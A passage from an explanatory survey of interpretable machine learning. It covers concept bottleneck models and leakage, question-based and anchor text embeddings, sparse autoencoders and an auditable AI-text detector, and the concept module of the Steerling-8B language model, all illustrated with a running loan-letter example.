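Tapli and colleagues' bottleneck with random strings as concept names was over 85% accurate. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why such results are possible. In the paper's setup, a frozen network turns an image into a list of activations a. An ordinary linear classifier with weights W would use a directly. The paper's bottleneck instead computes concept scores c = Pa, where P is a matrix of random numbers that replaces the concept directions.

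Suppose the activations vary along only m independent directions, even if there are many more coordinates. Then a = Uz, where the columns of U are those directions and z records how far the image lies along each. The scores are

c = PUz.

If there are at least m random concepts, different values of z practically always give different scores. One can therefore solve for z and recover the activations:

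a = U(PU)†c,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by PU. Applying the original classifier gives

Wa = WU(PU)†c.

This is just another linear classifier, with weights WU(PU)† on the random concepts, and it makes exactly the same predictions as the original.

The classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the letter with embedding (3, 1) a score of 5. The same score can be computed from two arbitrary concepts, 0.5 × first coordinate + 2 × second coordinate, and first coordinate − second coordinate. The letter scores 3.5 on the first concept and 2 on the second, and weights of 0.4 and 1.8 give a total of 1.4 + 3.6 = 5. These weights also reproduce the original score for every other letter. The lender could call the concepts "financial distress" and "gratitude", and no accuracy test would reveal that the names were invented.

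Real activations don't lie exactly on a flat subspace. By a related theorem, enough random projections also preserve distances on a curved surface, so a flexible predictor can still recover most of the information. When Schmalwasser and colleagues added random concepts in an experiment on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the original network. Named concepts from common sources did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

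The reconstruction normally needs a weight on every random concept, so a predictor limited to a few concepts per decision can't easily perform it. This is a reason to prefer short formulas even when the concepts are suspect.

### Testing the concepts with a correct rule

To test concepts separately from the predictor, researchers need images for which they know every concept and the correct rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-generated images of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The task is to identify which of 36 kinds of object an image shows, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

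They taught the extractor its concepts in different ways and measured accuracy twice, first with the usual predictor trained on the extractor's scores, then with that predictor replaced by the correct rule for getting from concepts to objects. A rule like "red, striped and square means a red striped square" works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| How the extractor learned the concepts | Concepts recognised correctly | Accuracy with trained predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
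|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects per image, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects per image, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Images of a very different kind, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
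| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect in every case because it learned to compensate for whatever the scores actually measured. With the correct rule, concepts learned from abstract patterns gave 21% accuracy. Averaged over all the concepts, the extractor was 98% accurate on images like those it had learned from, but only 77% accurate on the task images.

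Labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from a description, led to 85% concept accuracy but only 4% accuracy with the correct rule, barely better than guessing. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture, and an extractor can be right most of the time even if it often misses the ones that are present. Grounding DINO had learned from natural photographs, so shapes on a white background were a hard test for it. The 4% shows that high concept accuracy can hide missed concepts, but it is not an estimate of how Grounding DINO performs on photographs.

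### Why random mistakes matter less than systematic ones

An extractor learned the concepts almost perfectly even when a quarter of its labels were wrong at random. To see why, suppose a lender's letters are labelled 1 if they mention a missed payment and 0 if they don't. If a random 25% of the labels are wrong, the average label is 0.75 for letters that mention a missed payment and 0.25 for the others. An extractor trained on enough of these labels learns less extreme scores, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

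Another labeller answers "yes" to every letter that mentions a missed payment or a bank. This labeller is wrong about the letters that mention a bank but no missed payment, again 25% of the total. The extractor can reproduce these mistakes because mentions of a bank are visible in the embedding. It learns "missed payment or bank", and more letters labelled the same way won't help.

More generally, according to Schmalwasser and colleagues, labelling errors don't pull the extractor away from the true concept if they are uncorrelated with the network's activations. They suggest using the average correlation to choose between labelling programs, but their results give little support for this. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), the reverse of their order under the correct rule.

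Their test for concepts learned from other images looks more useful. It trains a classifier to distinguish those images from the task images. If the classifier succeeds easily, the concepts probably won't transfer. On Elements, this measure correlated with the extractors' actual errors at more than 0.9. The test requires no concept labels for the task images, but it assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets.

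### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Alshami and colleagues compared six bottleneck models that learn from human concept labels. Three pass only yes/no answers to the predictor, and the other three pass richer scores. The table shows the range of task accuracy for each group.

| Dataset | Yes/no concepts | Richer scores | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
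| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 categories. A predictor given the true yes/no values of all 40 was right about 12% of the time. The models with richer scores were about six times as accurate, although all six models recognised at least 98% of the concepts correctly. Most of their accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the concepts' yes/no values. The leakage scores support this, since the yes/no models had almost no leakage on any dataset.

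On birds, the yes/no models performed no worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) even reports a better result for them, 72.4% against 67.5% for a standard model with richer scores.

 

One method groups images by typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, so correcting one concept also updates the others. Yes/no concepts seem to reduce accuracy mainly when there are too few of them for the task.

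Preventing leakage doesn't guarantee that a concept is valid. Alshami and colleagues also used pictures of birds altered to replace one attribute with another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance, and detected that the old one was missing in 50% to 61%. They had probably memorised the list of attributes for each species. Margeloiu and colleagues point out that in the standard version of this dataset, all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels. A model can therefore predict "wing pattern" correctly by recognising the species from its head.

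Maps of the image regions behind each concept score also suggest that concepts don't always match their names. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. Using one mapping method, Alshami and colleagues found that only 26% to 40% of the highlighting for bird concepts fell on the right part. Another method gave 53% to 68% for the same models, so these figures depend as much on the post-hoc methods as on the concepts.

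In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people correct a model's concept scores. In their benchmark, models sort pictures of robots into two fictional types, using a known rule about body parts. A black-box model was right 88% of the time. The table shows a standard bottleneck model before and after someone replaced all its uncertain concept scores with the true values.

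| Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the right concepts, a person and the model together outperformed the black box. With automatically labelled concepts, correcting the scores to their true values reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. This corrected no errors, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on leaked information in the scores that any rounding destroys. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

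The benchmark also shows that corrections by people or programs help less when the mistakes in them are systematic. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain, but the language model's achieved only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

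### Do matching prototypes look alike?

Prototype networks don't depend on names, but people may similarly assume that a patch matches its prototype because of what they see in both. Training doesn't enforce this. If yellow-billed cuckoos usually appear in bright light, two patches may match because of the light, while a birdwatcher who sees two yellow bills will assume that the bills matched.

Developers can show people a new patch with several prototypes, hide the network's scores and ask which prototype is most similar. If people often disagree with the network, its "this looks like that" explanation will mislead them. Even when they agree, people and the network may choose the same prototype for different reasons, so the developers should also change the patch's colour, texture and lighting separately and measure how much each change affects the network's similarity score. A lender could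 do the same with letters, rewriting one in a different style without changing the facts.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model. He calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation supplies the information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in a known place, so that correcting a concept changes only that concept.

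He encourages this by adding a term to the training objective. The term penalises the model if its final prediction is wrong when all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values and the extra information is kept. The model therefore has to learn to use correct concept values when it gets them.

His main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model uses only these concepts, while another also has 500 unnamed numbers. The second identified 73.3% of the birds and the first 47.6%, but they recognised the concepts about equally well (93.7 against 93.9 on a scale where 50 is chance). The second also benefited more from corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights. Two versions of the concept-only model that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the overlap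 between the concept-only model and the one with unnamed numbers was only 2.0.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They also show that the model with 500 extra numbers gives its named concepts similar importance relative to each other, but not that the concepts account for most of its decisions. For example, if five named concepts have weights of 1, 500 unnamed numbers have weights of 0.05, and every input can vary between 0 and 1, the five largest weights all belong to concepts. Yet the concepts can change the total by at most 5, while the unnamed numbers can change it by up to 25.

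Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models in his own tests stopped benefiting from corrections when concepts were missing. He has no direct way to guarantee that information about a concept stays in the place meant for it, and relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. He also accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading correlations, though he considers this a problem of neural networks in general. He agrees that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning.

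He replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model chose that species. Twenty-two concepts can't explain why the bird belongs to its species, but they completely determine the model's decision if the predictor receives only yes/no answers about them. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs an explanation of the model's decision. For a birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species, the more accurate model with a partial explanation may well be the better choice.

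The accuracy of the explanation also depends on where the model puts the extra information. If the information has its own channel, the lender can calculate how many points came from named concepts and how many from unnamed numbers, and tell the applicant. If it is mixed into the score for "mentions a missed payment", the explanation wrongly attributes its effect to a missed payment.

### What to ask for

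A lender considering buying a concept model should first ask how the model's scores compare with the judgements of people who have read a sample of the lender's own letters. The supplier should report results for each concept, separately for letters that do and don't contain it. If only 5% of letters mention a missed payment, an extractor that never finds one is 95% accurate. A random sample of 200 letters would include about ten that mention a missed payment, so the lender should add more of them.

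The supplier can use the same sample to check for leakage by training the predictor on the human yes/no labels and comparing its accuracy with that of the full system. If the full system is much more accurate, it is using something else in the letters. An even easier test is to round the system's own scores to yes or no, which needs no human labels. If accuracy falls sharply, officers' corrections are likely to do harm. The supplier can also replace the concepts with the same number of random directions. If accuracy hardly changes, the system's accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

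The lender can test what a score responds to by editing letters. Adding a sentence about a missed payment should raise the score for missed payments and leave the score for "lost a job" unchanged, while changing the writer's tone or spelling should affect neither. The lender should also let its own officers correct the concepts on past applications with known outcomes. If accurate corrections make decisions worse, the lender shouldn't offer corrections to applicants as a remedy.

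## Can text embeddings be given readable dimensions?

Most concept models perform one task, such as recognising birds, using a list of concepts that someone wrote for that task. A text embedding is used for search, clustering and classification, so readable dimensions would have to cover almost anything a text can be about. Researchers have tried replacing the embedding's coordinates with answers to thousands of yes/no questions, or keeping the embedding and training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split it into features that people can name.

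### Answers as coordinates

Oda and colleagues illustrate the question-based approach with "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?" The sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" gets the answers yes, no and yes, so its embedding is (1, 0, 1). A news item about the resignation of a health minister would get (1, 1, 0). The dot product of the two embeddings is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, and their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. A reader can see that the texts count as similar because both are about health. But a sentence about a study showing that exercise is bad for health would have the same embedding as the first sentence, (1, 0, 1).

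Avoiding such confusions takes many more questions. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used language models to write and answer them, a method they called QA-Emb. They developed it with neuroscientists who wanted to know which properties of language drive activity in different parts of the brain. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a brain scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and two smaller language models answered them for each stretch of ten words. A linear model used the answers to predict activity in about 100,000 small regions of each person's brain.

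On new stories, the average correlation between QA-Emb's predictions and the measured activity was 0.116. This is low, presumably in part because many of the regions have little to do with language. QA-Emb still scored 26% higher than Eng1000, an older readable set of 985 features based on which words tend to occur together, and 5% higher than embeddings from BERT. It scored 7% lower than the best embeddings from the LLaMA language models.

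For one participant, 29 questions outperformed all 985 older features (0.122 against 0.118). A neuroscientist can read 29 questions and look up where in the brain each one matters. The weights for the question about descriptions of a physical setting pointed to areas that earlier research had linked to places. This is unusually good evidence that the answers measure what they are meant to measure, because it comes from outside the language model.

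QA-Emb did less well at search. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 questions for matching search queries with documents, and Benara and colleagues scored each search 1 if the right document came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. QA-Emb averaged 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. Combining the two raised the average to 0.80, so the questions added slightly to what keywords capture.

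### Who answers the questions?

A clear question is useful only if the model answers it correctly. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of texts with known yes/no answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average, but it was close to chance for "Is the input about math research?" The texts that weren't about math research came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models misclassified most of them. Individual mistakes mattered little in the brain study because each prediction combined many questions and many stretches of text. A single wrong answer about a loan applicant's letter would not be averaged out in this way.

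Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text is also expensive. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, estimated that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million short articles with GPT-4o-mini would cost $244,551. Their alternative costs $41. A language model answers each question for about 1,000 texts, and a small network then learns to predict the answers from a black-box embedding of each text. The predictions match the language model's answers 96% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a similar shortcut for QA-Emb. Since most questions don't apply to most texts, agreement can be high even if the network misses many "yes" answers.

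In these versions, which need less computation, the opaque step is now the one that produces the answers. When an officer sees "mentions a missed payment: yes", a small network has predicted that answer from the letter's embedding, without access to the text. If "I never missed a payment" and "I missed a payment" have similar embeddings, both letters will probably get the same answer. Thousands of answers computed from about 1,000 coordinates can also preserve much of the information in the embedding regardless of the questions, as random concepts did for image classifiers. Good performance on standard tasks is therefore weak evidence that the answers are correct.

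The choice of threshold adds to this doubt. The small networks output a probability of "yes", and Oda and colleagues found that performance peaked when they counted every probability above about 30% as a yes. The best-performing embedding therefore contains "yes" answers to which the networks assigned a probability below 50%. They warn that people may disagree with many of the answers if the threshold is too low. A higher threshold would make the answers more trustworthy but the embedding less accurate.

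### How many questions must a person read?

Early question sets contained many vague questions to which almost every text got a "yes". Sun and colleagues avoid this by first grouping similar texts, then showing a language model one group together with its neighbours. The language model has to write questions that get a "yes" only for the first group. For whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" fails because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because of giraffes. A question about using echolocation works, and it would also apply to bats, which weren't in any group. The researchers score each question on a small sample of texts:

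quality = share of "yes" inside the group − share of "yes" outside it.

They measure readability by counting the questions to which both texts in a pair get a "yes", and call this count cognitive load. Their questions reduced the average count from 1,467 to 449, which is still more than most people would read to find out why two sentences are similar. The measure also ignores questions on which the texts differ, and an applicant would need those to understand why their letter was treated differently from another one.

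Oda and colleagues arranged the questions in a hierarchy to shorten the list. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 groups, split each group into five, and repeated the split twice. A language model wrote ten questions for each group, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. This left four levels, with 213 broad questions at the top, then 861, then 3,462, and 13,914 specific ones at the bottom. A developer can choose a level to suit the task. The researchers think the third offers the best balance, because the fourth adds many more questions to read for a small gain in performance.

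They can also compute the embedding with specific questions but show the reader broader ones. Each specific question is linked to the broad question it most nearly implies, so several shared answers may be combined into one. This shortens the explanation without changing the similarity score, but the broader description may not be true of the text. In one of their examples, a question about whether a text is related to health or medical conditions is replaced by one about whether it discusses "physical or anatomical concepts". An article on health insurance would fit the first but not the second. For many pairs of specificity levels, a program that checks logical implication accepted a little over two-thirds of the links, so a reader could often see a statement that doesn't follow from the answers.

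Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of the questions by hand, and they say a fuller human evaluation is still needed. Without one, we know from the number of questions how much there is to read, but not whether readers would understand the similarity score afterwards.

### Comparing a text with known texts

Another way to avoid thousands of questions is to describe a text by its similarity to a few hundred others, which *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) calls anchor texts. To cover a wide range of subjects, *LDIR* chooses anchors by repeatedly adding a text whose embedding is far from those already chosen. Each coordinate of the new embedding is the cosine between the text's black-box embedding and that of one anchor. In one example, a paper on recognising names in text scored 0.76 against an anchor on a similar subject and 0.36 against one about antenna design.

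The table compares the approaches on the same standard tests. "Similarity" is the rank correlation with human ratings of how alike two sentences are, "clustering" measures how well automatically formed groups match the true topics, and "search" measures how high relevant documents rank in the results. A perfect score on each is 100.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
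| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 10.6 | 24.0 |
| Questions, level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Questions, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Questions, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| LDIR anchors | 500 | 82.8 | 38.7 | 46.7 |
| AnglE (black box) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Using questions as dimensions moderately reduces accuracy in judging similarity and grouping texts, but it works badly for search. Even the longest list of questions scores well below BM25, which gets 43.2 by matching keywords. A search often depends on a detail, such as the name of a particular drug, that general questions don't cover.

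The anchors come closer to the black box's performance with only 500 numbers, but those numbers are harder to interpret. A reader can look at both texts and still not know why the cosine is 0.76 rather than 0.5. Wang and colleagues rate the method's interpretability as "medium". When they measured similarity by word overlap, which anyone can check, the score for similarity fell from 82.8 to 22.3. Nearly all the useful information therefore comes from the black-box comparison. They also tried four encoders, trained on tasks such as judging grammar or sentiment, so that each number would reflect a narrower kind of similarity. On three of the test sets, this version averaged 61.4, compared with 74.4 for Sun and colleagues' questions.

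### Splitting an embedding into features

A sparse autoencoder starts from the opposite end, with an existing embedding and no list of concepts. Its designers assume that an embedding can encode thousands of concepts but that any one text involves only a few of them. SPINE applied an early form of this idea to embeddings of single words in 2017. The network has two steps:

h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d.

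The first step, the encoder, turns the embedding x into a longer list of feature activations h. The function σ usually replaces negative values with zero. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the embedding from those activations. Each column of W_d is the direction in the embedding space that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|,

where the first term measures the error in rebuilding the embedding and the second pushes most activations to zero. Many newer versions drop the second term and simply keep the k largest activations.

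Suppose an autoencoder for loan letters has three features with directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). It describes the letter with embedding (3, 1) by activating the first feature at 2 and the second at 1:

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1).

The lender's classifier has weights (2, −1), so one unit of the first feature adds 2 points and one unit of the second adds 1. The letter's score of 5 is therefore made up of 4 points from the first feature and 1 from the second. This would be a readable explanation if the lender knew that the first feature stood for steady work and the second for a promise to repay. A developer can also train a new sparse classifier directly on the activations.

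A sparse autoencoder's features don't come with names, so O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used language models to name them in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. For each feature, one language model was given the five abstracts that activated it most, along with some that didn't activate it, and proposed a name. A second model was given only the name and predicted whether the feature would be active on six other abstracts. The median correlation between its predictions and the feature's actual activity was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the autoencoder's size. Because the names are based on the strongest examples, they may fit worse when a feature is only weakly active.

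Features are easier to name when fewer of them are active at once, but then the autoencoder loses more information. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured both effects in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, using a search system with 8.8 million passages. The original embeddings scored 0.411, on a scale where 1 means the right passage always comes first. Embeddings rebuilt from about 128 active features per passage scored 0.371, and from about 32, 0.328. To measure coherence, they showed a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't. The model identified the passage that didn't 76% of the time with 128 active features and 86% with 32.

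The researchers also tested the names on people, which is rare in this research. Annotators who saw the names of a passage's active features picked that passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. They also correctly predicted which of two passages the search system would rank higher in at least 90% of cases. But the other nine passages in the first task were random, so knowing the general subject would usually have been enough to pick the right one. The task doesn't show that the names would distinguish similar passages, such as one about a borrower who missed a payment and one about a borrower who never did.

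Search engines can use the autoencoder features in place of keywords. The most accurate version scored 0.368, twice BM25's 0.183 and not far below the original embeddings. The features kept much more of the black box's accuracy on this task than yes/no questions have on similar tasks.

### What researchers have found with the features

Named features let people adjust a search in ways that are hard to express in a query. O'Neill and colleagues removed one feature from a query's embedding, strengthened an unrelated one, and had a language model guess from the new search results which features had changed. The model's guesses were about 20% more accurate than when another language model reworded the query instead, comparing changes that kept the query equally close to the original. The researchers used only features with very reliable names, so this result is a best case.

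Features can also suggest why some texts lead to a certain outcome. A researcher trains an autoencoder on texts with known outcomes, picks out the features that predict the outcome, and reads their names as hypotheses, so nobody has to think of the hypotheses beforehand. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that Movva and others obtained this way in 2025. News headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more engagement and, unsurprisingly, restaurant reviews that mentioned food safety came with lower ratings.

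In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to collections of documents. They ran each document through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of 65,536 features in the text. To compare two collections, they counted how many documents in each activated a feature. They found, for example, that the chatbot Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Having a language model compare the collections directly cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

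In another test, they hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the patterns, while a language model found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

Their most convincing result concerns the training data of Tulu 3, another language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the texts and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and confirmed that it had learned the phrase, which it sometimes used even in answers about programming. The feature names only had to be good enough to lead the researchers to the pattern, because they checked it by reading the texts and testing the model.

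### An auditable detector of AI-written text

A detector used to accuse students of submitting AI-written work needs to give reasons they can contest. Dugan and colleagues built one from autoencoder features, using activations inside the language model Gemma 2 2B rather than a finished embedding. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. The researchers kept only features whose predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.7. A sparse linear classifier then used these features to decide whether a text was AI-written.

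The table gives F1 scores, which combine false accusations and missed cases into one number. A perfect detector scores 100. The last two columns give each detector's score on texts from new sources.

| Detector | Similar to training texts | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable features of style and grammar | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Neural network trained to detect AI text | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
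| Named features from that network | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features from the original Gemma model | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

Features taken from the trained detector were, like the detector itself, weak on the COLING test. Features from the original Gemma model, with autoencoders adapted to the task's texts, were less accurate on familiar sources but much better on COLING. Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma had already learned what AI text looks like from its general training. Discarding the badly described features lowered the score of the detector built on the original Gemma features by at most 1.6 points on any of the three tests. With unadapted autoencoders, discarding them lowered the COLING score by 8 points.

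Readable features also exposed a problem with a second dataset, in which every trained detector could tell human peer reviews from AI-written ones almost perfectly. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in more than 54,000 AI reviews and 11 human ones. This may reflect how someone generated the dataset more than how AI writes in general, and a university could remove the feature. Another strong sign was the word "potential", which also occurred in about 15,000 human reviews. A student can check whether they used the word and argue that many people do.

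To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. If the description and the feature's weight are right, the detector's score should change by a predictable amount. For the well-described features, predicted and actual changes correlated at about 0.8 on peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 on more varied texts. In an informal check with exact search patterns, about half of the descriptions were perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a description might say that a feature responds to "Tom" when it responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". The usual tests miss this error if "Tom" never appears without "Hello" before it.

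### How real are the features?

An autoencoder can represent the same embedding in more than one way. In the loan example, activating the first feature at 3 and the third at 1 would also give (3, 1). The letter's score would then consist of 6 points in its favour and 1 against, instead of 4 and 1 both in its favour. Both versions use two features and rebuild the embedding perfectly. A penalty on the sum of the activations would select the original version because its sum is 3 instead of 4, but a smaller sum is not evidence that steady work or anything else explains the letter.

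Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different features, although O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier research in which some features recurred across independently trained autoencoders. When O'Neill's team made their own autoencoders larger, some features stayed almost the same, others split into narrower topics, and a few had no clear counterpart in the smaller version. A lender who wants to explain decisions with such features should train several autoencoders and be suspicious of any feature that appears in only one.

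Korznikov and others reported in 2026 that random baselines match trained autoencoders on some of the usual interpretability metrics, so high scores on those metrics can't show that training has discovered the concepts a network uses.

Simpler methods often do better than sparse autoencoders when people already know which concept they want to detect. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and others trained classifiers for 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the original activations, even with few examples or wrong labels. Wu and others found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than autoencoders at detecting 500 concepts. After these results,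 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoders a lower priority, though researchers at the company later worked on the detector of AI-written text.

Users can also struggle to interpret the features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five doctoral students half an hour to explore a news classifier through its autoencoder features. The students liked the software, but some found features that they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own examples. All five worked on interpretability, so loan officers would probably have more trouble interpreting the features.

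### Discovering a concept and then using it

Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. A researcher who wants to find every letter that mentions a missed payment can train a classifier or ask a language model. But if the aim is to discover what else in the letters predicts default, the researcher has no concept to put into the classifier. An autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts, including some the researcher would recognise immediately but had not thought to test. They also argue that autoencoders do worse on known concepts because a compressed copy of an embedding can't contain more information than the original.

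Movva helped develop one of the successful applications the paper cites, but the distinction fits the other evidence well. In the Tulu 3 case, the researchers confirmed the pattern with new prompts, so it didn't matter whether another autoencoder would have had the same features. The defence doesn't cover searches that find nothing. Jiang and colleagues point out that the available features depend on the autoencoder's training data, so a harmful pattern may go unnoticed because no feature represents it.

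The two approaches also fail in different ways. An officer can correct a wrong answer to a yes/no question by reading the letter, because the question has a fixed meaning. An autoencoder feature has a definite value, but its name is a guess about what that value measures, and correcting a wrong name requires studying how the feature responds to many letters.

A lender could therefore use an autoencoder to find concepts, then write questions to check for them in each letter. Suppose a feature that predicts default seems to respond to letters about borrowing from relatives. Staff would first read a sample of letters to check whether the pattern is real and whether it is a fair reason to refuse a loan. If so, they could add the question "Does the writer say they have borrowed from relatives?" to a short scoring system. A language model would answer it from the text of the letter and point to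 the relevant sentence.

Sun and colleagues predicted answers from embeddings to avoid the cost of asking a language model, but that cost hardly matters here. Their estimate works out to less than $3 per million answers, and a million answers would cover 20 questions about each of 50,000 letters. Even if long letters cost many times more to process than short articles, the lender could afford to have the model read every letter. The language model would still be a black box, but an applicant could dispute any of its 20 answers by pointing to what the letter says.

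## Can a large language model be trained to be interpretable?

A lender can check a language model's answers about a letter by reading the letter, but can't see how the model reached them. The model first turns each word into an embedding, and every later step is arithmetic on numbers that people can't interpret. Some researchers therefore train language models whose calculations include quantities that people can interpret.

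Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far more than earlier models of this kind. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and describes it fully in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For any passage it writes, it can show which words of the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training passages are similar. Guide Labs doesn't claim that the training passages caused the output.

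### Five conditions

A language model scores every word in its vocabulary, and words with higher scores are more likely to come next. Suppose a model is drafting a reply to a loan applicant, and its explanation is that the concept "late payments" added two points to the score of "refuse". Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable with respect to one kind of explanation if it meets five conditions.

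The first three concern cause and effect. *Nativeness* requires the concept's value to be part of the calculation that produces the score, not an estimate made afterwards by a second model. *Agreement* requires the explanation to predict correctly what happens when someone changes the concept. For example, if the explanation says that "late payments" adds two points to the score of "refuse", removing that concept must lower the score by two points, within a stated tolerance. *Validity* requires the change to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data.

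The other two conditions concern meaning. *Interpretation* requires "late payments" to accurately describe what the value encodes. *Coverage* requires that the concepts together account for at least a stated share of the prediction and that the explanation report the rest. A leaky concept can meet the first three conditions but fail interpretation, as in the paper's example of a value labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

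A model can satisfy all five without being understandable as a whole. Guide Labs describes the definition as a "targeted guarantee", not a claim about every neuron.

### Splitting a score into concepts

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers h, and the score of a word y is the dot product of h with that word's output weights W. Steerling has a concept module between these two steps. Two small networks read h and give each concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction, which the module multiplies by the activation. This splits h into three parts:

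h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

There are 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, which the model develops on its own. Because the score is a dot product, it splits in the same way:

score of y = (named · W) + (unnamed · W) + (remainder · W).

Suppose h is (3, 1) and the output weights for "refuse" are (2, −1), so its score is 5. A named concept with direction (2, 0) is active at 0.9 and contributes 3.6 to the score. An unnamed concept with direction (1, 1) is active at 0.8 and contributes 0.8. The remainder is (0.4, 0.2), which contributes 0.6.

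This split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. If the first direction were random, the remainder would change to compensate and the total would still be 5. Switching off a concept changes the output only if the remainder stays fixed, because recalculating the remainder would cancel the change.

Training therefore has to make the model's output depend on the concepts. Guide Labs penalised the model when its activations did not match the concept labels on the training text. For much of the training, it also randomly replaced the model's values for the named concepts with the labelled values, so that the output weights had to learn to use them. It randomly dropped part of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it.

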